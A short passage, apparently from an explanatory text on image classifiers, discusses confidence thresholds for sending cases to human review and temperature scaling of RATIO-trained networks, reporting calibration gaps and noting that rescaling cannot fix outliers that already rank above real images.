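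A threshold set from the network's own confidences on in-distribution images adjusts to such a drop in confidence, but a fixed rule such as "ask a person below 80%" would send many correct answers for review. Augustin and colleagues rescaled the confidences with a temperature chosen to bring average confidence close to accuracy. The average gap that remained between the two was 2.7 points for RATIO with a radius of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for normal training. Rescaling changes no labels and hardly affects the AUC, so it cannot help where an outlier already ranks above a real image.
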